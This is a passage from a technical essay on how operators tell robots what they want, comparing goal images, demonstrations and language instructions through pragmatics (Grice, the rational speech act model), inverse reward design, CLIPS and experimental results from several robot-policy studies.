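A goal video adds a route and a speed, so it can show a slow movement, but it can't show how hard the gripper squeezes. The person who films the video chooses the intermediate states. If a video generator produces the video, the generator's training data largely determine those states. An operator can also draw a route on an image to specify one object's path without filming the rest of the scene.

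Other planners find intermediate states without the operator's help. Graph Anchors takes them from past recordings. Sakib and colleagues also mention SAGE, which trains a subgoal generator for LeWorldModel, and PILOT, which produces visual subgoals with a video model.

Masip, Swinnen and colleagues (2026), in *FF-JEPA*, go further and remove the goal image altogether. They keep LeWorldModel's encoder and predictor and train a second network, the latent planner, on embeddings from successful Push-T demonstrations. This network takes the current embedding, or the last few subgoal embeddings, and predicts the embedding 25 steps later. CEM then searches for actions that lead there, and the process repeats. They compared two versions over 256 episodes per setting. The deterministic version outputs a single prediction, and the diffusion version samples from the plausible ones:

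| Setting | LeWorldModel, with goal image | FF-JEPA, deterministic | FF-JEPA, diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last 25 steps of a demonstration | 94.5% | 77.0% | 96.1% |
| Last 75 steps | 3.5% | 88.7% | 91.8% |
| Random starting position | 0.0% | 81.3% | 82.4% |

The large gains come in settings where latent distance to a faraway goal is known to fail. With 200 carefully selected demonstrations instead of 8,318, the diffusion version still succeeded in 76.2% of trials from random starts.

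But the latent planner has learned only one task, moving the block to the position where the demonstrations end. An operator who wants the block somewhere else would need other demonstrations. The demonstrators and whoever decides which demonstrations count as successful therefore choose both the goal and how the planner reaches it. In the tests, success depended only on the block's final position and angle. If the same standard were used to select kitchen demonstrations, one in which the door stood open would pass.

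The deterministic version could also propose a state that no demonstrator would have chosen. It is trained to minimize squared error, and the prediction with the lowest expected squared error is the average. If half the demonstrators carried the mug to the left of the stove and half to the right, the average embedding could correspond to a mug above the stove, whereas the diffusion version can select one side.

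### One permitted route

Even a complete video doesn't show which of its features matter. If the door is shut in every frame, the operator may want it shut, or nobody may have needed to open it that day. The same frames show a radio on the windowsill and a half-lowered blind, and $J_{\text{video}}$ penalizes changes to these too.

The difference between a route and a rule appears when the robot can't follow the video exactly. Suppose the video shows the mug passing to the left of the stove, but today a stool stands in the way. The robot could cut across a corner of the stove, which puts the mug 10 cm off the filmed route for three frames. It could also go around the other side of the stool, 25 cm off the route for five frames. If the embedding records the mug's position in centimetres, the costs are

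$$3 \times 10^2 = 300 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 5 \times 25^2 = 3{,}125$$

so the planner sends the mug across the stove. The operator may have filmed the detour precisely to keep the robot away from it. More videos could supply more permitted routes, and one of them might happen to avoid the stool, but the cost would still measure distance from a filmed route rather than contact with the stove.

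## Why a picture does not say what its sender wants

The filmed detour around the stove could reflect a rule or just the route someone happened to take that day, and the frames would be the same either way. Ludwig Wittgenstein made a similar point in *Philosophical Investigations* (1953) with a picture of a boxer in a particular stance, which people can use to show someone how to stand, how not to stand, or how a particular man once stood. A photograph of a mug on a stove could likewise be an instruction to put the mug there, a warning not to, or a record of where it was.

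A goal-image planner avoids this ambiguity because it treats any image in its goal input as a state to bring about. AnySafe has a separate input for states to avoid. But neither input specifies which features of the image matter, a problem Wittgenstein discusses a few pages later. If a teacher points to two nuts and says "two", the pupil may take the word as a name for that group of nuts. The teacher can say "this number is two" instead, which helps if the pupil knows what a number is. An operator who supplies only a photograph can't add a word like "number". The operator might want the mug in that place, a mug of that colour, that number of mugs on the shelf or a tidy counter below.

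### Pictures and negation

Sol Worth, who studied film and photography as communication, argued in 1975 that pictures cannot express negation. Every picture leaves out countless things, and Worth's point, as Gross explains in *Sol Worth and the Study of Visual Communications*, was that a picture can't specify which of them its maker means to deny. A photograph of a shelf without a vase is also a photograph of a shelf without a radio or a cat.

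Worth counted the red bar on a no-smoking sign as language laid over the picture, so in his view the sign is not a counterexample. Giora, Heruti and colleagues (2009), in *When we say no we mean no*, also treat such marks as similar to language. They point out that a "no right turn" sign doesn't mean "turn left", even where left is the only other way to go. A crossed-out picture therefore rules something out without supplying a goal.

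Suppose the operator draws a red bar across a photograph of the mug on the stove, to mean that the mug should not be there, and uses the result as a goal image. The planners described so far have no training that would teach them what the bar means. No outcome can reproduce the bar, so the closest match is probably still the mug on the stove.

Philosophers disagree about what the missing negation implies. Tim Crane and Mark Sainsbury conclude that pictures have a different kind of content from sentences. Alex Grzankowski rejects this in *Pictures Have Propositional Content*, though he grants that nobody can express a negation by depiction alone. A picture of a red tomato doesn't depict the tomato as not green, because it would then have to depict endless other negative facts that no viewer would notice. Grzankowski treats this as a limit of the medium and holds that a picture's content is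 still propositional, like a sentence's. Someone can hold up a painting of Napoleon's coronation and say "This is not how it was", so the painting must have content that the speaker can deny. If he is right, a designer can leave the image unchanged and add the negation with a separate symbol, as AnySafe's second input in effect does.

Viewers sometimes read negation into a picture. *Can Negation Be Depicted?* (2023) analysed the captions that people gave to photographs and manga illustrations, and found some evidence that people recognize certain images as expressing negation. *Can pictures say no or not?* reaches a similar conclusion from a pilot study of advertisements. These findings are compatible with Worth's argument, because the viewer may be supplying the negation. A photograph of a row of hooks with a mug on all but one may prompt the caption "one mug is missing", but only from someone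 who expects a full row. Latent distance compares the photograph with predicted outcomes without using a viewer's expectations.

### What words can express

Negation is only one of several distinctions that an operator can make with a word or two but not with a photograph of the finished job:

| Distinction | Instruction | What the photograph leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | "Don't put anything on the stove" | Whether the stove has to be empty or just happened to be |
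| "Any" | "Put any mug on the shelf" | Whether a green mug would do as well as the blue one in the picture |
| "Only" | "Put only the mug on the shelf" | Whether the rest of the shelf has to stay clear |
| "If" | "If the mug is clean, put it on the shelf" | What to do with a dirty mug |
| Importance | "It must be upright, ideally with the handle to the right" | Which of the two to give up if the robot can't manage both |
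| Reason | "Put it on the shelf, because the toddler can reach the counter" | Whether another high place would do if the shelf is full |

Latent distance fills all of these gaps in the same way, by making every detail that the encoder registers part of the goal, with a weight that the operator didn't choose. The planner therefore prefers the blue mug even when any mug would do. If it can't match both the mug's upright position and the direction of its handle, those weights determine which it gives up. The photograph doesn't show why the mug should be there, so the planner can't infer that the top of the fridge would also keep it away from the toddler.

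### Implicature

People leave many of these things out of spoken instructions too, and listeners usually fill them in. The philosopher H. P. Grice used the term "implicature" for the meaning a speaker conveys beyond the literal words. Abell's *Pictorial Implicature* explains Grice's theory and extends it to pictures.

On Grice's account, speakers mean something when they intend to produce a belief in the audience and expect this to work because the audience recognizes the intention. Listeners assume the speaker is cooperating, which means being truthful, relevant and clear, and giving as much information as the listener needs but no more. If someone says "I ate salad" when asked about lunch, the listener concludes that the speaker didn't also eat a burger, because a cooperative speaker would have mentioned it.

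Abell's main example is the figure on the door of a women's toilet. Taken at face value, it shows a woman with a triangular dress and a head that floats above her shoulders. Viewers know that no such women exist and see no reason why anyone would depict one there, so they conclude that the figure stands for an ordinary woman. Similarly, an operator who gives a robot a black-and-white photograph of the kitchen doesn't want it to look for a grey mug.

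Such inferences are appropriate only if someone chose the picture to communicate. Worth and Gross distinguished interpreting what we see by its causes from interpreting it by what someone meant to convey. An observer might guess that a man with a crew cut, an upright posture and a slight limp once served in the armed forces, because service often has these effects. If the man also wears a veterans' pin, the observer can take the pin as a message.

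In most goal-image benchmarks, the goal is a later frame from a recording, so nobody chose it to convey anything. The planner is therefore right to copy it, but a high score doesn't show that the planner would do what a person wanted if they had picked the same image for a reason.

### The rational speech act model

The rational speech act (RSA) model expresses Grice's idea in terms of probabilities. Michael Frank and Noah Goodman introduced it in 2012 to predict how people interpret single words in simple games. It models pragmatic inference, in which a receiver works out what a sender wants by considering the message, the situation and what else the sender could have sent.

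Let $m$ be a message and $g$ a possible goal with prior probability $P(g)$. The model has three parts:

$$L_0(g \mid m) \propto \mathbf{1}\{m \text{ fits } g\}\,P(g)$$

$$S_1(m \mid g) \propto \exp\big(\alpha\,[\ln L_0(g \mid m) - c(m)]\big)$$

$$L_1(g \mid m) \propto S_1(m \mid g)\,P(g)$$

The literal listener $L_0$ rules out the goals that don't fit the message and keeps the rest. The sender $S_1$ prefers messages that would lead this listener to the right goal, with a penalty $c(m)$ for effort. A higher $\alpha$ means the sender chooses more carefully. The pragmatic listener $L_1$ infers the goal that would best explain the sender's choice.

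Suppose that it is morning, the mug is on the counter and the window blind is up. The operator has three photographs of the kitchen, all taken in the evening with the blind down. They show the mug on the shelf, in the sink and on the counter. The operator wants one of three things, all equally likely beforehand: the mug on the shelf, the mug in the sink, or the blind down. A photograph fits a goal if it shows that goal achieved. With $\alpha = 1$ and no cost for effort, these are the probabilities that the sender picks each photograph:

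| Photograph, blind down | Sender wants mug on shelf | Sender wants mug in sink | Sender wants blind down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mug on the shelf | 1 | 0 | 1/4 |
| Mug in the sink | 0 | 1 | 1/4 |
| Mug on the counter | 0 | 0 | 1/2 |

The last column is calculated from the literal listener's probabilities. The first two photographs each fit two goals, so the listener would choose the blind with probability 1/2 after seeing either one. The third fits only the blind, so the listener would choose it with probability 1. Dividing 1/2, 1/2 and 1 by their sum gives the sender's probability of choosing each photograph.

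Suppose the operator picks the photograph of the mug on the shelf. From the entries in the first row, the pragmatic listener assigns a probability of $1/(1 + 1/4) = 80\%$ that the operator cares about the mug and 20% that the operator cares about the blind, because an operator who cared about the blind would more likely have picked the photograph in which the mug hasn't moved. This listener puts the mug on the shelf and leaves the blind up, whereas a listener who copies the picture also lowers the blind.

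The conclusion depends on which goals the listener considers. Suppose the operator might have a fourth goal, wanting both the mug on the shelf and the blind down, and all four goals are equally likely. With these three photographs, an operator who wants both always picks the same photograph as one who cares only about the mug. The probability that the operator wants the blind down then rises to 54%, and the listener should probably ask.

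If the operator also had a photograph of the mug on the shelf with the blind up, but still picked the one with the blind down, the probability rises to 83%. The chosen image is the same in both cases, but here the operator passed over a photograph that showed the mug's place without the lowered blind.

### A listener that copies

A latent-distance planner would do the same thing in all of these cases, because the goal embedding is the same whether the operator chose the photograph from three, four or a thousand. The cost function has no term for the sender, the unused photographs or the time of day the picture was taken. If the encoder registers the blind and the arm can reach it, a plan that lowers the blind gets a better score.

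Even the RSA model's literal listener keeps several goals open if they all fit the picture, but the planner has a single goal, in which every detail the encoder registers counts. A better encoder or predictor wouldn't change this. An encoder that ignored blinds would help here, but it would fail an operator who wanted the blind down.

### Treating images and demonstrations as evidence

A system can instead treat an image as evidence of what the sender wants. Researchers have treated demonstrations, examples of success and stated rewards this way. Shah and colleagues' method uses the same idea to infer people's preferences from the state in which they left a room.

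*Pragmatically Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations in Multi-Goal Environments* (Caselles-Dupré, Sigaud and Chetouani, 2022) gives an example with three blocks. The green and red blocks are close together, and the blue one is further away. A teacher wants to show that blue should be next to green. Moving the blue block to the green one also puts it next to red, so a learner can't tell which neighbour matters. A better teacher moves the green block to the blue one, away from red.

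To infer the goal, the learner calculates how likely its own policy would be to produce the demonstration $d$, a series of actions $a_i$ in states $s_i$, if it were pursuing each possible goal:

$$P(g \mid d) \propto P(g)\prod_{i} \pi(a_i \mid s_i, g)$$

Suppose the learner would move either of the two relevant blocks with equal probability, and the only possible goals are "blue next to green" and "blue next to red". If the teacher moves the blue block, the demonstration has probability 0.5 under both goals, so it doesn't help the learner distinguish them. If the teacher moves the green block, the probability is 0.5 under the first goal and perhaps 0.01 under the second, where this move would make little sense. The learner then assigns the first goal a probability of 98%.

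Caselles-Dupré and colleagues trained simulated robot arms to teach and learn in this way, with three blocks and 35 possible goals. The teacher earns an extra reward when it reaches its goal and can recover that goal from its own movements, which favours demonstrations with a clear purpose. The learner trains on its own movements in the same way. Together, the two changes sped up learning and reduced confusion about goals, especially when demonstrations were few.

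The last frame of the better demonstration would also make a clearer goal image, since it shows the green and blue blocks together and the red one on its own. But only a listener that infers goals would benefit, because a latent-distance planner would try to reproduce the positions of all three blocks whichever image it was given. The teacher in these experiments also told the learner after each guess whether it had found the right goal, which an operator might not do.

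Several photographs can provide similar evidence without a demonstration. *Few-Shot Goal Inference for Visuomotor Learning and Planning* (Xie, Singh and colleagues, 2018) trains a classifier on many earlier tasks so that it can learn to recognize success in a new task from only a few images. A planner or reinforcement-learning agent then uses the classifier's output as its objective. Xie, Singh and colleagues tested the method on simulated rope handling and navigation, and on a real robot that arranged objects. If the mug is on the shelf in every example while the glass is in a different place each time, the classifier can learn that the glass's position doesn't matter. The earlier tasks also affect which differences it treats as important.

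How strongly a shared detail indicates what the operator wants depends on how the operator collected the photographs. Suppose the blind in this kitchen is down half the time. If the operator doesn't care about the blind, five photographs from five random days would all show it down with probability 1/32. If the operator wants it down, all five would show it down. A listener who started at even odds would be 97% sure that the operator wants the blind down. But if the operator took all five photographs on one evening, the shared detail is very weak evidence. A classifier that receives only the five images can't tell these cases apart.

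Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) apply the same reasoning to written rewards in *Inverse Reward Design*. They assume that a designer picks a reward that leads to good behaviour in the environments the designer has in mind. Let $\tilde w$ be the stated reward, $w$ a candidate for what the designer really wants, and $V_w(\tilde w)$ how good the resulting behaviour would be according to $w$. Then

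$$P(w \mid \tilde w) \propto P(w)\,\frac{e^{\beta V_w(\tilde w)}}{\sum_{w'} e^{\beta V_w(w')}}$$

where $\beta$ reflects how carefully the designer chooses. The sum runs over the rewards that the designer could have written instead, much as the RSA sender chooses among possible messages.

In the main example of "Inverse Reward Design", a designer rewards a robot for reaching a target and for preferring dirt paths to grass, without considering lava. The robot later encounters a map with lava. The reward was designed for maps without lava and worked well there, so it is not evidence that lava is harmless. The robot therefore considers many possible values for lava and plans cautiously. In simulation, it was much less likely to cross lava than a robot that took the reward literally.

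If the operator took the goal photograph before anyone put a lit candle on the counter, the choice of photograph is no evidence that the robot is allowed to pass the mug through the flame.

### CLIPS

CLIPS, the system presented in *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues, 2024), comes closest to a listener in Grice's sense. It watches a person start on a task, receives an instruction that may be ambiguous, and uses both to work out how to help. In one example, the person puts three plates on a table and asks for forks and knives, and CLIPS has to infer that the table needs three of each.

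CLIPS uses inverse planning, which infers the goal that would explain a person's actions, whereas ordinary planning looks for actions that reach a given goal. It assumes that the person has a goal $g$ and a joint plan $\pi$ for the person and the assistant, and usually takes actions that reach the goal efficiently. It also assumes that any instruction the person gives mentions a few important steps of the plan. A language model then estimates how likely someone would be to express those steps in the observed words.

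Let $s_t$ be the state at time $t$, $a^h_t$ the person's action and $u_t$ what the person says, which is often nothing. CLIPS updates its beliefs with

$$P(g, \pi \mid \text{observations}) \propto P(g,\pi)\prod_t P(s_t \mid s_{t-1}, a_{t-1})\,P(u_t \mid s_t, \pi)\,P(a^h_t \mid s_t, \pi)$$

where $a_{t-1}$ stands for the previous actions of both. The assistant's own actions don't count as evidence of the goal. Otherwise, it might notice that it hasn't moved and conclude that the person doesn't need help.

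CLIPS then takes the action with the lowest expected cost over all the plans it infers are possible. If the person asks it to open a red door and there are two, it opens the door that leads to both gems the person might want, rather than the door that leads to only one.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues tested CLIPS on 30 problems in a grid world, where a person needs keys to reach one of four gems, and on 25 problems in VirtualHome, a household simulator. For the grid world, 100 people also judged what the person wanted and how the assistant should help. The table compares the methods there. "Correct help" is the share of a method's chosen keys and doors that were right, and "complete help" is the share of the right ones that it chose:

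| Method | Probability given to the true goal | Correct help | Complete help | Plan length relative to CLIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPS | 0.74 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Human raters | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.85 | – |
| Instruction without actions | 0.55 | 0.90 | 0.83 | 1.26 |
| Actions without instruction | 0.31 | 0.43 | 0.40 | 1.68 |
| Literal reading, most efficient version | – | 0.65 | 0.54 | 1.55 |
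| GPT-4V | 0.29 | 0.39 | 0.37 | – |

No method could always identify the goal, because some problems fit several goals equally well. In VirtualHome, CLIPS gave the true goal a probability of 0.63, compared with 0.37 from the instruction alone and 0.25 from the actions alone. A literal reading of the instruction led to plans 48% longer than those of CLIPS.

The benefit of the extra inference is clearest in comparison with the literal baseline, which uses a language model to interpret the instruction but ignores the person's goal and movements. When the person asked for one red key but needed two, the literal versions didn't infer the second key, while CLIPS picked up both. CLIPS's goal inferences also correlated with the average human rating at 0.93, compared with 0.85 for a typical individual rater.

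The comparison with GPT-4V is weaker evidence. GPT-4V is a 2023 model that received only a still image and written rules, without worked examples, while CLIPS had an exact symbolic description of the scene. We can infer little from this result about the models of late 2026.

The tests were also favourable to CLIPS in other ways. There were few enough possible goals for it to check every one. When Zhi-Xuan and colleagues measured how helpful the plans were, they used a simulated agent in place of a person, and it cooperated much as CLIPS assumes a person would. They wrote the problems themselves, to cover different kinds of ambiguity. CLIPS also can't ask a question when it is unsure, and they leave adding this ability for future work.

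### What a world model would need

The formula for CLIPS also shows why a better world model alone would not be enough for a planner to infer what its operator wants. A world model supplies an equivalent of $P(s_t \mid s_{t-1}, a_{t-1})$, which describes how actions change the scene. That factor is the same for every goal, so it cancels out when CLIPS compares goals. All the evidence about what the operator wants comes from the other two factors, the probabilities of the operator's words and actions.

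The world model is still useful for calculating these probabilities. To judge whether someone who wants the mug on the shelf would first clear a space there, a system has to predict what doing so would achieve. But it also needs at least four things that training on video alone may not provide.

The listener needs a set of possible goals, with some idea of how common each is. In the example with the blind, the probability that the operator wanted it down rose from 20% to 54% when the listener considered one more goal. Video of kitchens may show that people often put mugs on shelves, but it seldom shows which of the resulting details they cared about.

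Another is a model of how people act on their goals. Video contains evidence of this. After researchers train an additional network on labelled examples, the encoder of V-JEPA 2 can help predict what a person in a kitchen will do next. But a correct prediction can still leave the goal unknown, since people reach for the same cupboard for many reasons. Recordings of a remote-controlled robot are even less informative, because the person controlling it is usually out of frame.

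The system also needs a model of how people choose messages, including which other photographs they could have sent. Ordinary video rarely shows someone choosing a goal photograph, a robot acting on it, and the person accepting or rejecting the result. Engineers could collect such records, or write down assumptions about the sender as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues did. If those assumptions are wrong, the inference can be wrong too. For example, the system might infer something from the photographs an operator didn't send, when the operator just grabbed the first one on the phone.

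Finally, the system needs information about what the operator could see when choosing the picture, when the picture was taken and what has changed since, but a goal embedding contains at most what is visible in the picture.

With all of this, a planner could weigh the goals as CLIPS does:

$$a^* = \arg\min_a \sum_g P(g \mid \text{photograph, situation})\,J_g(a)$$

Here $J_g(a)$ is the cost of the action sequence $a$ if $g$ is the goal. An existing predictor could supply the forecasts for every $J_g$, but each goal needs its own cost function. One might depend only on the mug's position, and another only on the blind. Latent distance to the photograph is a single cost that depends on both.

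## Goal images and language instructions compared in experiments

Robots have done better with language instructions in some experiments and with goal images in others. Words can state a purpose or a condition that a photograph leaves out, which is a reason to expect instructions to do better. The results are mixed partly because each experiment measures both how much information the instruction or image contains and how well the system can match that kind of input to the scene in front of it.

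### Early tests, 2021 to 2024

Nair, Mitchell and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Language-Conditioned Robot Behavior from Offline Data and Crowd-Sourced Annotation*, ran the early test that is closest to goal-image planning. Their method, LOReL, forecasts video frames with a learned model and searches with CEM. The objective is a network $R$ that estimates whether the robot has carried out a written instruction $\ell$. It compares the picture at the start, $s_0$, with the forecast $\hat s_H$:

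$$a^*_{1:H} = \arg\max_{a_{1:H}} R(s_0, \hat s_H, \ell)$$

The simulated arm could reach a drawer, a faucet and two mugs. The training data were 50,000 episodes of random movement, each with an automatically generated description of what had changed. The network took a description and the first and last frames of an episode as input. It learned to accept the right description and to reject descriptions of other episodes, as well as the right description when the two frames were in reverse order.

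Across six tasks, such as closing the drawer or turning the faucet left, planning with instructions succeeded in 56% of trials. Nair and colleagues also tried planning with a picture of the object in its desired position. When the objective compared pixels, the planner did about as badly as random actions, because it matched the arm's position in the picture without moving the objects. LPIPS, a similarity measure that uses a trained network's features, did better but was still about 30% worse than instructions.

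The goal image specified the arm's pose, which the instruction did not. But LOReL's network had learned from labelled episodes what counts as closing a drawer, and the two image measures had no such training. So the result doesn't show how well a goal image would have worked with an equally well-trained objective.

Training also explains how well LOReL handled new wording. When nine volunteers creatively rephrased the instructions, for example as "Spin nozzle left", success fell only to 46%. Without a language model pretrained on ordinary text, success was 21%.

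A year later, words did far worse than pictures. Cui, Niekum and colleagues (2022), in *Can Foundation Models Perform Zero-Shot Task Specification For Robot Manipulation?*, looked for goals that are easier to supply than a photograph of the robot's own kitchen. They used CLIP, an encoder that gives images and captions embeddings in the same space, to search recordings from a simulated kitchen for frames in which the robot had achieved the goal. For picture goals, the score compares two changes:

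$$\cos\big(\mathrm{enc}(o_t) - \mathrm{enc}(o_0),\; \mathrm{enc}(g) - \mathrm{enc}(g_0)\big)$$

Here $o_0$ and $o_t$ are the robot's first and current images, and $g_0$ and $g$ might be pictures of a closed and an open microwave. The subtraction should remove much of what the two pictures have in common, such as the colour of the microwave. The table gives the share of the 25 best-matching frames that really showed the goal achieved:

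| Goal | Correct frames |
|---|---|
| Pictures from the same kitchen | 90.8% |
| Pictures from the web | 60.7% |
| Drawings | 41.9% |
| Text | 9.8% |
| Frames chosen at random | 11.4% |

The scores behind these averages varied widely between tasks. Scores for drawings, for example, ranged from 0% to 98%. In another of the paper's settings, all four kinds of goal scored between 11% and 25%.

CLIP learned from internet captions, which probably mention a microwave more often than whether its door is open. LOReL's network learned from descriptions of changes, so it could use text that CLIP could not. Cui and colleagues also note that their method works only when success changes how something looks, not when the goal is a position. The test therefore left out position goals, where a photograph should help most.

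Web pictures were still good enough to learn from. A policy trained on fixed recordings with the CLIP score as its reward reached 91% of an expert's performance, compared with 81% for imitation of the same recordings.

*Octo* (Ghosh, Walke and colleagues, 2024) presents a robot policy that accepts either a goal image or a language instruction. The policy, which later served as the baseline for V-JEPA 2-AC, learned from 800,000 robot episodes. During training, the program randomly blanked out the instruction or the goal image so that the policy could work with just one of them. On tasks with a WidowX robot arm, success was 25% higher with goal images than with instructions. A goal image shows where the object and the gripper should end up, which a short instruction rarely describes. But Octo had also trained more with goal images, because any later frame in a recording can serve as a goal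 and many recordings had no instructions.

An operator can also combine a goal image with a language instruction. *Using Both Demonstrations and Language Instructions to Efficiently Learn Robotic Tasks* (Yu and Mooney, 2022) combined a demonstration with an instruction. In the earlier example with three blocks, the blue block ends up next to both the green and the red one, and adding the words "next to the green block" would specify which neighbour matters.

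### Instructing a robot by editing a picture

In these tests, the goals were ready before the trial began. In practice, an operator has to produce one, and the effort this takes may decide which kind of goal people use. *ImageInThat* (Mahadevan, Mutlu and colleagues, 2025) had people give instructions by editing a picture of a simulated kitchen. Users drag objects to new places and click on cabinets or drawers to open them. The software adds each change to a timeline as a new picture.

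Ten people completed four tasks this way: storing pantry goods, sorting fruit, preparing a stir-fry and washing dishes. They also did the same tasks by typing a list of steps into a similar timeline. Half the group used the text version first, to balance out practice effects. Mahadevan and colleagues counted an error when a participant left out a step, added an unnecessary one or split one step into several. These are the averages per task, except for usability, which participants rated once for each method:

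| Measure | Editing images | Writing text |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 110.8 s | 363.9 s |
| Errors | 2.26 | 2.55 |
| Missing steps | 1.26 | 2.00 |
| Confidence that a robot would understand (1 to 7) | 6.42 | 4.71 |
| Usability (0 to 100) | 87.8 | 61.8 |

Editing images took about 70% less time than writing the steps, a difference too large and consistent to be chance even with ten participants. The difference in total errors could easily be chance, but participants left out significantly fewer steps when they edited images. One participant said writing the steps was like "a game of blindfolded chess", because they had to remember where everything would be after each move.

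The study probably exaggerates the advantage of images. Participants had to write every step separately, with one object per step. Mahadevan and colleagues call this the worst case for text and the best case for image editing. Someone who could write "wash the dishes" to a system that works out the steps would need only a few seconds.

The confidence ratings also don't show that a robot would have understood the participants' instructions, since no robot carried them out. In a separate test, GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, translated picture sequences into robot code. It succeeded in all ten attempts at each of two tasks with apples and bowls, in eight of ten at washing an orange and in seven of ten at stacking donuts. In six of the orange attempts, it also moved a second orange that should have stayed in place. In three of the donut attempts, it added code to rearrange some spoons. These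 errors show that a model can misread pictures that people consider unambiguous, though a newer model would probably make fewer such mistakes.

ImageInThat has an advantage over an ordinary goal photograph because it records which object the user moved at each step. This record shows which differences between two pictures are deliberate. A planner that receives only the last picture does not get this information. Mahadevan and colleagues expect policies that take goal images to have trouble with these pictures, because an object dragged to a new place can have the wrong size or perspective there, making the picture an out-of-distribution goal.

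### Subgoal images generated from instructions

π0.7, a VLA that the company Physical Intelligence released in April 2026, can receive generated subgoal images along with its written instructions. Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026), in *π0.7*, explain that "open the fridge door" leaves out how the robot should grasp the handle. A picture of the next few seconds can show this, especially from the cameras on the robot's wrists.

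A separate image generator makes these pictures. Ai and colleagues call it a world model, although it takes an instruction instead of an action. It draws a subgoal image $g$ from a distribution

$$g \sim p(g \mid o_t, \hat\ell_t, m)$$

where $o_t$ is the current camera view, $\hat\ell_t$ is the instruction for the current step, and $m$ contains labels for speed and quality. The system requests a new picture whenever the step changes or four seconds have passed. π0.7 then chooses the actions without a search. In training, only a quarter of the examples included subgoal images, so the policy can also work without them.

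The pictures helped most when the instruction was unusual or the robot unfamiliar with the task:

- Asked to "pick up the object I would use to eat soup", or given similarly indirect instructions, π0.7 did better with subgoal images.
- The training data showed robots moving food from the fridge to the microwave but never back. When the instruction asked for the reverse, the subgoal images were critical for success.
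- They improved shirt folding on a large two-armed robot for which there were no folding data. π0.7 succeeded there in 80% of trials, about the same as experienced human operators who were trying the task on that robot for the first time.
- On short new tasks, such as wiping headphones or spinning a desk fan, π0.7 did about equally well with and without the images.

These comparisons add images to language instructions, so they don't show whether images alone would work better than instructions. The image generator has 14 billion parameters, compared with the policy's 5 billion, and it learned from images and videos on the web. Some of the improvement may come from that extra knowledge rather than from the use of images.

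The formula also shows that the generated picture can't add anything about what the operator wants, because the instruction is the generator's only source for that. The generator fills in missing details with what usually happens. If the fridge handle is loose and the operator wants the robot to pull the edge of the door, the picture will probably still show a gripper on the handle, unless the instruction mentions the problem.

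### What people leave out

People leave a great deal out of their instructions. In *The Human-VLA Communication Gap* (October 2026), Xu and Wu measured how much people omit and tested how robot policies perform with such instructions. The study uses no goal images, but it is the most detailed evidence on the language side of the comparison.

In the first part, 50 students with no robotics experience watched videos of a simulated robot arm doing 15 tasks. For each one, they wrote what they would say to another person who was to help with the same thing. Xu and Wu divided each task into $K$ events, such as putting one banana in a bowl. An event has three components: an action, an object and a destination. They scored each of the 750 instructions in three ways:

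$$\eta = \frac{\text{components mentioned}}{3K}, \qquad \gamma = \frac{\text{components named directly}}{3K}, \qquad \delta = \frac{\text{separate steps expressed}}{K}$$

Suppose a robot is told "Put all the mugs on the shelf" when there are three mugs. The task has nine components and the instruction covers all of them, so the coverage $\eta$ is 1. But the robot has to look around to find out which mugs there are, so the instruction specifies only six of the nine directly, and $\gamma$ is 0.67. The instruction expresses three events as one step, so $\delta$ is 0.33.

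As tasks grew, instructions became longer, but not nearly fast enough to keep up:

| Events in the task | Words | Coverage ($\eta$) | Named directly ($\gamma$) | Separate steps ($\delta$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.1 | 0.95 | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 12.7 | 0.86 | 0.58 | 0.66 |
| 3 or more | 15.8 | 0.74 | 0.27 | 0.21 |

The participants mostly shortened instructions where the task allowed it. When the events had no common rule, 63% of instructions listed every step, compared with 12% when a rule such as "all the black objects" covered them. For tasks with an obvious purpose, such as clearing up toys, 55% of the instructions gave the purpose, and 9% listed the steps.

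Xu and Wu asked for instructions addressed to a person, because people may speak more literally to a robot. The figures may therefore overstate how much people leave out when they know a robot is listening.

### How robot policies cope with incomplete instructions

The second part tested three policies on 120 simulated tasks. Two policies, π0.5 and π0-FAST, are VLAs. The third, Cosmos3-Edge, predicts future video together with its actions. All three were further trained on Droid, the source of V-JEPA 2-AC's robot recordings.

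Xu and Wu sorted instructions by content, reference and composition. The content can be an action, an outcome or a purpose, and references can name things directly, depend on the scene or be missing. An instruction can list several events one by one, group them under one verb or describe them all as a set. These categories covered 96.7% of the students' instructions. A language model then wrote instructions of each type for every task. When 20 other people compared these with instructions the students had written, they picked out the human one 52.8% of the time, close to chance.

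The table gives success rates, with kitchen examples in place of the study's own. Each row changes one feature of a complete instruction. The last three rows cover only tasks with several events, which are harder:

| Instruction | Example | π0.5 | π0-FAST | Cosmos3-Edge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | "Put the blue mug on the shelf" | 38.0% | 22.0% | 33.0% |
| Outcome | "The blue mug should be on the shelf" | 33.5% | 18.7% | 29.0% |
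| Purpose | "I want the blue mug out of the toddler's reach" | 22.8% | 11.4% | 19.5% |
| Scene references | "Put the mug by the kettle on the shelf to the left" | 35.2% | 18.9% | 31.0% |
| Missing references | "Put it away" | 26.9% | 14.1% | 23.1% |
| Several events, complete | "Put the mug on the shelf, then put the glass on the shelf" | 23.5% | 8.2% | 20.1% |
| Several events, grouped | "Put the mug and the glass on the shelf" | 15.9% | 3.2% | 13.1% |
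| Several events, as a set | "Put all the dishes on the shelf" | 13.1% | 2.0% | 10.6% |

All three policies performed fairly well when they could get the missing detail from visual input. π0.5's performance dropped by 2.8 percentage points with references that depend on the scene and by 11.1 with missing references. It dropped by 4.5 points when the instruction stated an outcome instead of an action, but by 15.2 when the instruction stated only a purpose.

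π0.5's success rate fell by 10.4 points when the instruction described several events as a set. This was a smaller drop in points than when the instruction stated a purpose, but a larger proportional one (44% versus 40%), because the tasks involving sets had a lower success rate to begin with.

Xu and Wu also estimated how much each missing item lowered performance. Depending on the policy, a component that the robot had to find in the scene lowered it by 1.0 to 1.6 points, one that the instruction left out by 3.6 to 4.8, and an event that the instruction didn't list separately by 4.4 to 5.2. By these estimates, "Put all the mugs on the shelf" would lower a policy's performance by roughly 12 to 15 points with three mugs, mostly because the instruction doesn't list two of the events. These policies therefore do badly with the instructions that people naturally give for longer tasks.

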